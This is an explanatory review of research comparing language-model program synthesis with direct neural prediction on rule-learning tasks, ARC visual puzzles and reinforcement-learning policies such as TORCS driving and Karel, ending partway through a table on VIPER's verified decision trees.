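Two other agents, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, help separate the effect of the output type from the effect of checking. Both write code to train machine-learning models, test the results and try again. Singhal and colleagues ran them with GPT-5-Thinking and tools. AIDE-ML scored between about 49% and 55.5% on every task, and MLAgentBench also failed on most of them. These failures are the study's best evidence that the type of output matters, because both agents could experiment and measure their errors but returned a trained predictor instead of an explicit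 rule.

Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking fully solved only the parity of all the bits, a rule it can guess without calculating anything. Smaller open models without tools found parts of some rules. OLMo-3-32B reached 83.5% on the second pattern task and Qwen3-30B reached 80.4% on Dyck-2, but most of their other scores were near 50%. So asking for a program doesn't help much unless the model can also test its ideas as it works.

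The chosen programs were also far faster than GPT-5-Thinking, taking about 0.22 seconds per case. GPT-5-Thinking took about 54 seconds to label one case, so labeling 10,000 cases in a row would take more than six days. A trained network took under 0.02 seconds per case, but its answers were mostly useless.

### More data for the networks

Two hundred examples are very few for a neural network, so Singhal and colleagues trained one on up to 100,000 examples of three tasks. At length 100, it scored 50.7% on the parity of ten secret bits, 50.4% on the local rule followed by parity, and 59.9% on primes. It got nearly all of its training examples right, so it had memorised them. The theoretical bound for the shortest program that fits 100,000 examples guarantees at least 98% accuracy on all three tasks.

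That network had only 75 million weights, about a twentieth as many as the main network trained from scratch. The large networks were given only 200 examples, so the experiments don't rule out that a large network with a lot of data would succeed. Ten secret positions is also a particularly hard case. With three secret positions there are only 161,700 possible sets, but that task wasn't among the three tested with more data.

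Singhal and colleagues also varied the settings for training the large network on 200 examples. They tried five batch sizes and learning rates from 8 down to less than a millionth, where the learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights. The best score for ten secret bits at length 100 was 51.1%. On the second pattern task, the network could reach 100% at length 20 but no more than 65.5% at length 100.

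Networks that scored well had sometimes learned a shortcut. In the early version, the non-primes could end in any digit, and the network scored 90.3% on 100-digit numbers. Large primes always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so checking the last digit alone gets about 80% right. When the researchers allowed only non-primes with those endings, the score fell to 58.8%.

Programs can also memorise their training examples. With only ten labelled examples of the ten-bit parity task, the program method found a function that fitted its training examples perfectly but scored 49.3% on new ones. Each yes-or-no label can eliminate about half of the remaining sets of positions, so identifying the right set takes about 44 labels, and no method could have done it with ten.

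A network can also be trained on many tasks and then given examples of a new one. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes work by Garg and colleagues in which transformers trained on many artificial functions learned new linear functions and decision trees from examples in the prompt. RobustFill's direct network used the same approach. A network trained on thousands of different parity tasks would be a stronger baseline than any in the table, but someone would first have to know that the hidden rule was a parity function.

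### From 10 symbols to 100

The main tests use new inputs of the same length as the examples. In an out-of-distribution test, Singhal and colleagues gave both methods 200 examples of length 10, then inputs of length up to 100. The trained networks were often accurate at length 10, but their accuracy fell towards 50% as the inputs grew. The programs stayed perfectly accurate on pattern matching and on the parity of three secret bits.

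A loop helps with longer inputs only if the program expresses the rule in terms of the input's length. For strings of 100 bits, `sum(x[:50]) % 2` and `sum(x[:len(x)//2]) % 2` both give the parity of the first half, so they agree on every example of that length. Only the second still works on strings of 20 bits. In the early version, the programs for this task were perfect at every training length, but the results don't list any as working at all lengths.

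Some fixed-size networks can extend to longer inputs as a loop can, so Galanti's claim that they cannot is too strong for networks in general. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks, which read an input one symbol at a time and update an internal state. On a parity task, these networks suddenly began to generalise fully to longer sequences. The paper explains that internal states with the same meaning merged until the network behaved like a small machine, which for parity needs only the states "odd so far" and "even so far". It also reports that transformers generalise to somewhat longer parity sequences but not to arbitrarily long ones. All the large networks that Singhal and colleagues trained from scratch were transformers.

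Several researchers have tried to fix this by applying the same transformer layers repeatedly, much as a program repeats the body of a loop. The results are uneven:

- In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), one such design handled longer chains of links between facts in all six configurations, while another managed only three.
- In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), standard looped transformers learned formulas nested one or two levels deep. At three levels, the accuracy of one version fell from 100% to 10% on one of the tasks. The paper reports perfect length generalisation for tiny transformers of a different design.
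- *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained looped transformers on running totals over 32 bits. When the number of repetitions grew only with the logarithm of the input's length, they failed at every length beyond those in training.

A network can therefore learn a rule that works at any length, but its designer has to choose a structure that suits the rule. A language model that writes Python can use the language's built-in loops and choose a different structure for each task.

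### Rules the method missed

All the methods scored close to chance on the parity of SHA-256. Galanti attributes this to the lack of a short program that the method could exploit, but Python's standard library includes SHA-256, so the rule fits in under 100 characters. The validation examples would confirm the rule at once if the model proposed it. But the labels look random, so the model would have to guess that they come from SHA-256, whereas with ten secret bits it can calculate the answer from the examples.

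The method may depend partly on rules the model learned in training. Palindromes, nested brackets and prime numbers are standard programming exercises. But the secret bit positions can't have been in the training data, because the researchers drew them at random. The model had to work them out, although it had already learned about parity in general and how to solve linear equations.

The shifted prime task, which is to decide whether a number becomes prime when 47 is added, tests this more directly because few people would have had a reason to write that rule down. The program method's score fell from 100% to 80.6%. TabPFN, a neural network designed for small tables of data, scored 65.4%, the highest among the methods in Galanti's table that don't write programs. Five wordings of the prompt gave scores between 77.9% and 86.7%, so the drop isn't due to the wording of a single prompt.

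This result only partly answers the objection. The method does better than the other approaches on an unfamiliar rule, but it doesn't find the rule, since the right program would score 100%. A program that rules out numbers for which the sum has a small factor would score in this range. The shift makes the program only three characters longer, so the theoretical bound requires hardly any more examples. The model could also have tested every shift from 1 to 100 with a few lines of code. It apparently didn't do so, which suggests that the perfect scores on the standard exercises depend a good deal on the model's familiarity with them. Newer models may well do better.

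*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) explains that a system needs a prior, a ranking made before it sees the data, to choose among the functions that fit the examples. A language model's prior favours the kind of code people write. When this prior leads to a wrong program, the user at least gets a warning, because a program that is wrong on a fifth of all cases has almost no chance of passing 100 validation examples.

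*HYSYNTH* (2024) provides older evidence for the same conclusion. It asked language models for programs in domain-specific languages that are rare in their training data. Used directly, these programs solved between zero and five tasks in each area. But even the failed programs were useful for guiding a search. *HYSYNTH* counted which building blocks the model tended to use and had a conventional search try those first, which solved more tasks than either the model or the search did alone.

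The other main limitation is that Singhal and colleagues chose rules they knew to have short programs. This is reasonable for testing whether a system can find such a program, but it doesn't measure how often real problems have one. The spreadsheet tasks in RobustFill are better evidence on that point, though they come from a field where people already write formulas.

Singhal and colleagues also ran tests on ordinary tables of data, with 100 training and 100 validation examples per table. They rescaled and shifted the numbers at random so that the language model couldn't recognise a well-known dataset. On Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the program method scored 75.8% and TabPFN 77.7%. About 76% of the people in the original data earn less than that, so a program that always answers "no" would do about as well. Income depends loosely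 on many things, so there may be no short rule to find.

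## Visual puzzles: writing a program or predicting the answer

Singhal and colleagues tested rules they knew could be written as short programs. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a more open test. Its picture puzzles have rules involving things like symmetry, counting, falling objects and shapes that hide other shapes. Some of these rules are easy to write as code, but others are much easier to see than to define.

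Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, typically three, each with an input and an output, and one new input grid. The solver must work out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs, then gets two attempts at applying it to the new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

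In one puzzle, the input has two patterns of maroon cells side by side, with a blue vertical line between them. The output is the size of one pattern and has a teal cell wherever neither pattern has a maroon one. A person can solve it by imagining one half laid over the other. In Python, a few lines find the blue line and cut the grid there, and one more does the rest:

`output[(left != MAROON) & (right != MAROON)] = TEAL`

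A language model can write that function, or it can write the answer grid as text, cell by cell. Exact-match scoring works for both. Lucky guesses are not the problem they were in the yes-or-no tasks, because a ten-by-ten grid has 10^100 possible colourings.

### Two copies of one language model

In 2024, Li and colleagues used ARC for a controlled comparison. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model already trained on a lot of code. They trained one copy to write a Python function for each puzzle and another to write the output grid. Both copies received the same examples and the same new input.

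ARC has only 400 public training puzzles, so the researchers had to make more. They took 100 of these puzzles and wrote a "seed" for each, consisting of an English description, a function that solves the puzzle, and a function that generates random input grids. A language model then combined the descriptions to invent new puzzles and wrote code for them, which the researchers ran to produce the grids. They threw out puzzles whose code crashed, gave different answers on different runs, or did arithmetic on the numbers that stand for colours, which left 100,000 puzzles. Programs therefore produced most of the grids that the direct network learned from, although it was not given the code.

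The two copies then tried 400 public validation puzzles that neither had trained on. The program writer could write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle. When the cheap model GPT-4o mini had written all the training material, the program writer solved 11.1% and the direct network 13.5%. When the stronger GPT-4 had written the descriptions, the program writer solved 18.8% and the direct network 15.3%. Better training puzzles helped the program writer far more, but neither kind of output was clearly better. In RobustFill, by contrast, writing programs worked better on spreadsheet tasks. Li and colleagues note that their functions were more varied than RobustFill's.

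They also found that writing more seeds by hand soon stopped helping, while generating more puzzles from the same seeds continued to help.

### Was the difference luck?

Each method failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. This alone proves little, because with scores of 19% and 15%, two unrelated lists of successes would share only about 3% of all the puzzles. Two networks of the same kind can also solve different puzzles by chance, because training starts from random values and the program writer samples its programs at random.

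Li and colleagues therefore trained many program-writing networks and many direct-prediction networks from different random starting points, and compared which puzzles they solved. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but the correlation between the two kinds was not as strong. Some puzzles are better suited to code and others to direct prediction, at least for networks of this size with this training.

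In theory, both copies should reach the same answers given unlimited training puzzles, because a transformer can imitate practically any function. Li and colleagues say this makes the remaining gap between the copies interesting. It also means the gap could shrink as networks and training sets grow.

### Checking programs before trusting grids

The researchers then scaled up the experiment to about 400,000 training puzzles and allowed the program writer 20,000 attempts per puzzle. They also gave the direct network two kinds of help.

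The first kind of help was *test-time training*, which adjusts the network's weights separately for each new puzzle. Typically, the system hides the output of one example pair, trains the network to predict it from the other pairs, and repeats this with rotated or recoloured copies of the puzzle. The second was reranking, in which the system changes the puzzle in several ways and picks the answer with the highest probability across all the versions.

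| System | Validation puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 attempts and a majority vote | 38.0% |
| Direct prediction alone | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction with reranking | 35.3% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.3% |
| Direct prediction with both | 43.0% |
| Programs and direct prediction combined | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The direct network also trained on 100,000 puzzles that the program writer didn't get, so the gap between 38% and 43% is less informative than the results of the smaller experiment. The combined score is more impressive and comes from a simple procedure. The system tests each program on the examples, as RobustFill did. If at least one program reproduces them all, the system uses a program's answer. Otherwise, it uses the direct network's grid.

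The order matters because only the programs can pass or fail such a check. The direct network always produces some grid, so it makes a good fallback.

Roughly 9% of the programs that fit the examples were wrong on the test grid. When the combined system finds one of these programs, it doesn't use the direct network, which may have had the right grid.

Akyürek and colleagues later improved the test-time training of the direct network, left the program writer unchanged, and reached 61.9%, slightly above the average person's score. Their own system without either of Li's networks reached 47.1%. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that test-time training can't fully replace programs. The evidence is weak because the comparison removes both networks at once, so we can't tell how much the program writer contributed.

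### What happens with a few hundred attempts

The full system needed more computing time than Kaggle, the website that hosts the ARC competitions, allowed for the private test. Li and colleagues therefore entered a smaller version without test-time training and with only a few hundred programs per puzzle. The programs solved 4% of the private puzzles and the direct network solved 18%. Combined, they solved 19%, one percentage point more than the direct network alone.

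The private puzzles were harder for both methods, but the smaller search lowered the programs' score even on the public ones, from 38% to 14%. For example, if one in 5,000 of the programs that the network writes for a puzzle is correct, it has a 98% chance of writing at least one correct program in 20,000 attempts, but only about a 7% chance in 384. The direct network needs only a handful of attempts, so a low limit on attempts favours it.

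### Counting shapes and judging them by eye

To find out which puzzles suit which method, Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that each illustrate a single idea. Programs did best on ideas such as counting. The direct network did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, or nearer the top or the bottom.

This fits what code is good at. A function that counts objects works as well for seventeen as for three. But to recognise a "mostly horizontal" shape, a program must define which cells belong to the shape and how to measure it, and a definition that works for a neat bar may fail for a ragged blob.

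Li and colleagues also conclude that programs are better at combining several ideas in one rule, but the evidence for this is less direct. The direct network did well on ConceptARC as a whole, and they suggest that the program writer loses its main advantage when each puzzle contains only one idea. That's plausible, since code lets one function use the result of another, but a better test would vary the number of ideas and keep everything else the same.

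To compare the models with people, Li and colleagues sorted the ARC validation puzzles into five groups by how many people solve them. All the models beat people on the hardest fifth and did worse than people on the easiest fifth. Some rules are evidently short in Python but hard to spot by eye. Others are obvious to people, but the synthetic training puzzles didn't cover them.

### Switching methods in the middle of a task

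The combined system chooses one method for each puzzle. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025) argue in *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* that this fails when some steps of a task suit code and others suit prediction. Their examples come from tasks on lists of numbers. In one step, the program writer correctly found that the output was a running product, while the direct network produced garbled text. In another, the program writer divided by four instead of three, while the direct network got the numbers right.

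The TIIPS system first tries to write the whole program without guidance. If that fails, a second network predicts what the data should look like after the first step. The program writer then writes an operation aimed at that intermediate result and writes the rest without guidance. If this fails too, the system starts again with two predicted steps, and so on. The final output is always a program.

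TIIPS solved 20.1% of the list tasks that required unfamiliar combinations of operations. Free program writing solved 12.0%, and ExeDec, an older system in which predictions fix every intermediate result, solved 11.8%. All three systems used the same networks and tested the same number of programs. TIIPS was the only system to solve about 8% of the solved list tasks, so no ensemble of the other two would have matched it. On text-editing tasks, TIIPS had no advantage over ExeDec because the predictions were nearly always good. Both solved about 86%, while free program writing solved 6%.

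The networks were small, and Zenkner and colleagues did not compare them with a model that only predicts answers directly, because their scoring requires a program. The results still support Li and colleagues' suspicion that combining the two methods more closely would work better than choosing between them.

### The 2025 competition and very small networks

Chollet and colleagues released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in early 2025 and renamed the original set ARC-AGI-1. At least two ordinary people solved each of the new puzzles. The 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams, and its three best entries predicted grids directly.

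The winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private puzzles for about $0.20 each. NVIDIA researchers built it, and the company says it used a small language model with four billion weights. The team generated over 100,000 synthetic puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and used test-time training on each new puzzle. The runner-up, the ARChitects, used a network that fills in a whole grid, erases the regions where its predictions are least certain and fills them in again, 102 times in all. MindsAI, in third place, combined test-time training with a vote over altered copies of each puzzle.

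Programs did badly under the competition's limits. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work on Python solutions that scored 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120. Guillermo Barbadillo, who finished fifth and writes as ironbar, still considered code more promising in *Solution Summary*, because a computer can verify code and a system can improve it step by step by comparing its outputs with the correct ones.

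Direct prediction doesn't need a language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the competition's main paper prize, has only seven million weights, about a thousandth as many as the networks in the 2024 study. It starts with a draft answer and a block of working memory. It updates the memory several times, then revises the answer, and repeats these two steps up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1.

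CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It learns each puzzle from scratch at test time, in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Its training minimises the information needed to describe the puzzle, which is the same preference for short descriptions behind the learning-theory argument for short programs. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, spent an hour and a half training a small transformer from scratch that matched the Tiny Recursive Model.

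Chollet and colleagues call the weights of such networks programs too, because training shapes them to solve a particular task. But nobody can read these weights as a rule or edit a single step of that rule. In the terms of the 2024 study, these networks are direct predictors, and they weaken the argument that abstract puzzles need explicit code.

### Programs that improve with feedback

Systems that write programs did much better outside the competition's limits. Their developers replaced thousands of independent attempts with a loop in which a language model proposes a rule, the system tries it on the examples, and the model revises it based on which cells were wrong. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and consider it the central theme of 2025. One such system, by Eric Pang, writes Python and stores useful functions for later puzzles. Another, SOAR, also trains its language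 model on records of its own searches.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a widely noticed system from the company Poetiq. The system has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes the errors, and then combines several independent runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. In February, Imbue (2026) reported similar gains from an evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates and varies them. The search raised the score of the open model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%, and it reached 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

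These gains could come from the code or from the far greater computation that a refinement loop uses. Poetiq's system cost about $31 per puzzle, compared with $0.81 for asking Gemini 3 Pro once. A fair comparison would spend the same amount on repeated direct answers.

Jeremy Berman's work better separates the effect of code from the effect of checking. In December 2024, Berman's evolutionary search over Python functions scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a later version that kept the search but had the model write the rules as plain English instructions. The score rose to 79.6%. Language models had improved a lot in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that English works better than Python, but it does show that a refinement loop can work without code. A language model can follow the English instructions on the example inputs, and the system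 can compare the results with the example outputs.

Li and colleagues found that programs have an advantage because a system can test them on the examples. Any explicit rule that can be reapplied, including one written in English, has the same advantage. Python also runs reliably, whereas a language model may follow the same English instruction correctly on one grid and make a mistake on the next.

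At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide an evolutionary search for programs that describe the examples as briefly as possible. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

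AlexNot is fast enough that Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC within the competition's time limit. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC scored 24.03% in 2025, but on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference isn't an exact measure of what AlexNot added. Still, it suggests that symbolic search and direct prediction continued to complement each other on harder puzzles, even when the two systems had nothing in common.

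### Scores at the end of 2026

By late 2026, large commercial models had solved nearly all the puzzles in this format. The score table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, it lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

| System | What it produces | ARC-AGI-2 score | Source |
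|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | grid | 4% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Tiny Recursive Model | grid, after repeated revision | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
| AlexNot | program | 13.3% | Case and Danger |
| NVARC | grid, after test-time training | 24.0% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Berman's search | English instructions | 29.4% | Berman |
| AlexNot with NVARC | program or grid | 31.5% | Case and Danger |
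| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Python program | 54% | Chollet and colleagues |
| GPT-6.2 | grid, after reasoning in words | 95.8% | ARC Prize |

The systems were tested on different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so small gaps in the table are little evidence that one system is better than another. The systems also differ greatly in size and cost.

The large models don't fit neatly into either category of the 2024 study. They return a grid, but only after a long chain of reasoning that often proposes a rule, tests it against the examples and corrects it. Chollet and colleagues quote one model's reasoning, which includes a remark that the current solution might not satisfy the puzzle and a plan to look again. The amount of reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

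Li and colleagues predicted in 2024 that training direct predictors on more data was unlikely to help much, and that neither a purely neural nor a purely symbolic method would be enough. The first prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least if direct predictors are allowed to reason before they answer. The second is harder to judge because the large models are neural networks throughout, but they seem to test rules on the examples, as program-writing methods do. Unlike those methods, they don't produce a function that someone could run on another grid.

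ARC-AGI-2 can't be used to tell whether writing programs would still help the best models. One model solves 95.8% of the puzzles, so a second method can add at most 4.2 points. Chollet and colleagues warned in January 2026 that such models' reasoning depends heavily on what their training covered, so part of the progress may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

Progress was almost as fast on the competition's limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles and required prize winners to publish their code. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed it, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Chen's score won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal credits the year's advances to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but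 doesn't say how much each contributed to Chen's score. Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winner.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the organisers launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the single answer with a series of moves. The solver plays simple games without being told the rules or the goal, and must work out both by playing. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

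Much of that rise depended on what the models could remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 improved when the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. ARC Prize's software for comparing companies' models on equal terms lets a model carry forward only notes. Under those conditions, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. These gaps concern memory, so they provide little evidence about whether writing a program works better than predicting the answer directly.

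Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%. The paper that won first prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, describes a system in which a model uses code to search the full history of its observations and actions. The network chooses the next action, and the code carries out the search exactly. Li and colleagues found a similar division of labour between judging shapes and counting them.

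## Reinforcement learning: policies and training rules

An agent that plays games like those in ARC-AGI-3 needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes the policy to get more reward. Most policies are neural networks, but a policy can also be a short program. Early experiments with such programs gave some of the most striking evidence that programs generalise better than networks, but later tests found other explanations for much of the difference.

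Researchers can also have a computer search for a better rule for training networks, and the result can again be a program or a network.

### A racing driver in three lines

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared programs and networks in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step, the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and the acceleration. One of their acceleration programs comes to this, in simplified form:

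```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
error = target - engine_speed
acceleration = 3.97*error + 0.01*sum_of_last_5_errors + 48.79*(previous_engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

The program's target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The last line is a PID controller, a standard engineering method that reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. If the engine speed is steady at 0.35 and the car is off the centre line, the program sets the acceleration to about 0.20. If the engine speed has just risen by 0.01, the third term subtracts 0.49 and the car eases off.

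The program uses only two of the 29 sensors and aims for nearly the same engine speed everywhere. Conditions like the one in the first line made almost no difference on the easier of the two training tracks, where the best program without conditions took 61.60 seconds per lap and the best program overall took 61.56.

To find such a program, Verma and colleagues restricted the search to PID controllers joined by "if" statements, trained a network to drive, and searched for programs that imitated it. They had each new program drive a lap and recorded what the network would have done in the situations the program got into. A program that drifts towards a wall reaches states the network never visited, so recordings of the network's own laps don't include how to recover. When they left out either the restriction or these extra recordings, 12 hours of search produced no program that could finish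 a race.

The networks drove faster on the training tracks, but they all crashed on four new tracks, where the programs finished. The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors the program relied on failed half the time, it still drove 1,976 metres on the easier track, while the network crashed after 21.

### Slower networks can finish too

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs finished the new tracks because they drove slowly. The original reward at each step was

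speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − d)

with β = 1, where θ is the angle between the car and the track and d is the distance from the centre line. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β = 0.5, which halves the reward for progress and leaves the penalties unchanged. For a car on the centre line, going faster now pays only while the car points within about 27° of the track's direction, compared with 45° before.

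Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, the easier training track. Of those 13, 76% also finished one new track and 69% finished the other. Four of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg, the harder training track, and all four also finished both new tracks. The table shows average lap times in minutes and seconds.

| Track | Programs | Networks, original reward | Networks, cautious reward |
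|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 |

So networks can transfer to new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg beat the programs' lap times. It is harder to tell whether they are as reliable as the programs. An engineer can discard the 17 networks that never learned G-Track-1, but can't tell in advance which of the other 13 will crash on other tracks. All three of the original programs finished, but three is a small sample. If each had only a 70% chance of finishing a given track, all three would still finish about a third of the time.

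Speed also doesn't fully explain why the programs finished both new tracks. On G-Track-1, they were only seven seconds slower than the fast networks and 16 seconds faster than the cautious ones. Perhaps an even engine speed protects a car in sharp bends better than a low average speed does, but lap times aren't enough to tell.

Rajabpour and colleagues also suggest that the programs transferred because the search optimised them badly. A policy perfectly tuned to one track never learns to slow down for bends that the track doesn't have. They expect that programs would crash too if a better search found faster ones. They didn't test this, though it would be easy to test by rewarding speed more heavily in the program search.

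### Karel: seeing less of the grid

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues presented LEAPS, a system that writes Karel programs. LEAPS trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells, and some of its programs also worked on 100×100 grids, where neural networks nearly always failed.

However, the programs and the networks received different inputs. A Karel program can check only whether the cells next to the robot are clear and whether there is a marker in the robot's own cell. One of the networks received the whole grid, so almost everything in its input changed when the grid grew. Another received only the neighbouring cells but used an LSTM, a type of network that has a memory and is harder to train.

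Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the local readings plus the robot's last action. The last action matters on a staircase, for example, where the neighbouring cells can look the same on the way up and on the way down. They trained 30 copies for each task. These are the average scores on the large grid, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Task | LEAPS programs | Network that sees the whole grid | LSTM with local view | Simple network with local view and last action |
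|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network solved four of the five tasks and did better than the programs on three. A rule such as "follow the right-hand wall" works in a maze of any size, and it's much easier to learn from the neighbouring cells than from a picture of the whole maze. Much of the programs' advantage therefore came from their language limiting what they could observe. An engineer can give a network the same restriction, but has to know which observations to keep. On the small Harvester grid, however, the network with the local view scored 0.59, while the network with a full view scored 0.90.

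Two details limit the comparison. For three tasks, the researchers trained the simple network on every possible starting position of the robot and the goal, which may have helped it. LEAPS is also an old method for writing programs, and its programs for TopOff and FourCorner were imperfect even on the small grids, so its low scores partly reflect a weak search.

### Parking: two measures, two winners

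In the parking task, the agent has to drive out of a space between two parked cars. During training, the gap is between 12 and 13.5 units long, and in the test it is between 11 and 12. The program is a small state machine. It drives forward and to the left until it gets too close to the car in front, then backwards and to the right, and repeats this until it can get out.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks and tried each on 100 starting positions.

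| | Programs, training gaps | Programs, narrower gaps | Networks, training gaps | Networks, narrower gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Share of policies that always succeeded | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The networks lost far more of their accuracy than the programs did, but they started so much higher that they still succeeded slightly more often in the narrow gaps. There would be no reason to prefer a program if the policy had to be chosen at random, but someone who could test many policies and keep the best would choose one of the two programs that never failed.

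These results are some evidence that a program that works in training can be trusted further than a network that does. Two programs and six networks were perfect in training, and only the two programs stayed perfect. If the type of policy made no difference, there would be a 1 in 28 chance that the two policies that stayed perfect were both programs. But this evidence rests on only two programs. Rajabpour and colleagues also had to design the networks' reward themselves, and the TORCS results show how much that choice can matter.

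### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues still think that programs have an advantage and the usual tests are too easy to show it. They propose tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks have trouble learning. Their example is SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works well. An agent that looks for the shortest route has to remember where it has been.

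The program was written by FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and the system keeps the versions that score best. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on, using a queue of cells still to visit. The program scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes. Thirty networks with memory averaged 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones.

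The experiment is weaker than these scores suggest. The result for programs comes from a single run of FunSearch, so nobody knows how often FunSearch would succeed. The networks reached the goal only about one time in ten even in the small mazes. Because they failed to learn the task, their scores are little evidence of whether they would generalise after learning it. The language model had surely seen breadth-first search many times in its training data.

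The biggest problem is that the program and the networks again had different information. The prompt included instructions for reading the positions of all the walls and the goal, and the published program uses this map to plan the whole route before the robot moves. The networks apparently sensed only the neighbouring cells. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" the maze. A real robot without a map would have to walk back each time the search moved to a distant cell. The comparison would be fair if the program and the networks both had the map or both had only the local readings.

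The program is at least easy to inspect. It doesn't mark the starting cell as visited, a harmless mistake that may let the search return there once.

### What VIPER proved about decision trees

Programs may also be useful because people can prove things about them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used decision trees, which are among the easiest models for a computer to check. Their method, VIPER, trains a network and then trains a tree to copy the network's actions, a process called distillation.

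A small tree can't copy everything the network does, so VIPER concentrates on the situations where a mistake would lose the most reward. In the video game Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is flying away, but it matters a great deal just before the ball arrives. For each situation, VIPER calculates the difference in expected reward between the network's action and the worst possible action, then picks training examples in proportion to that difference. On Atari Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while an older copying method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

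Bastani and colleagues proved four properties:

| Policy | What they proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
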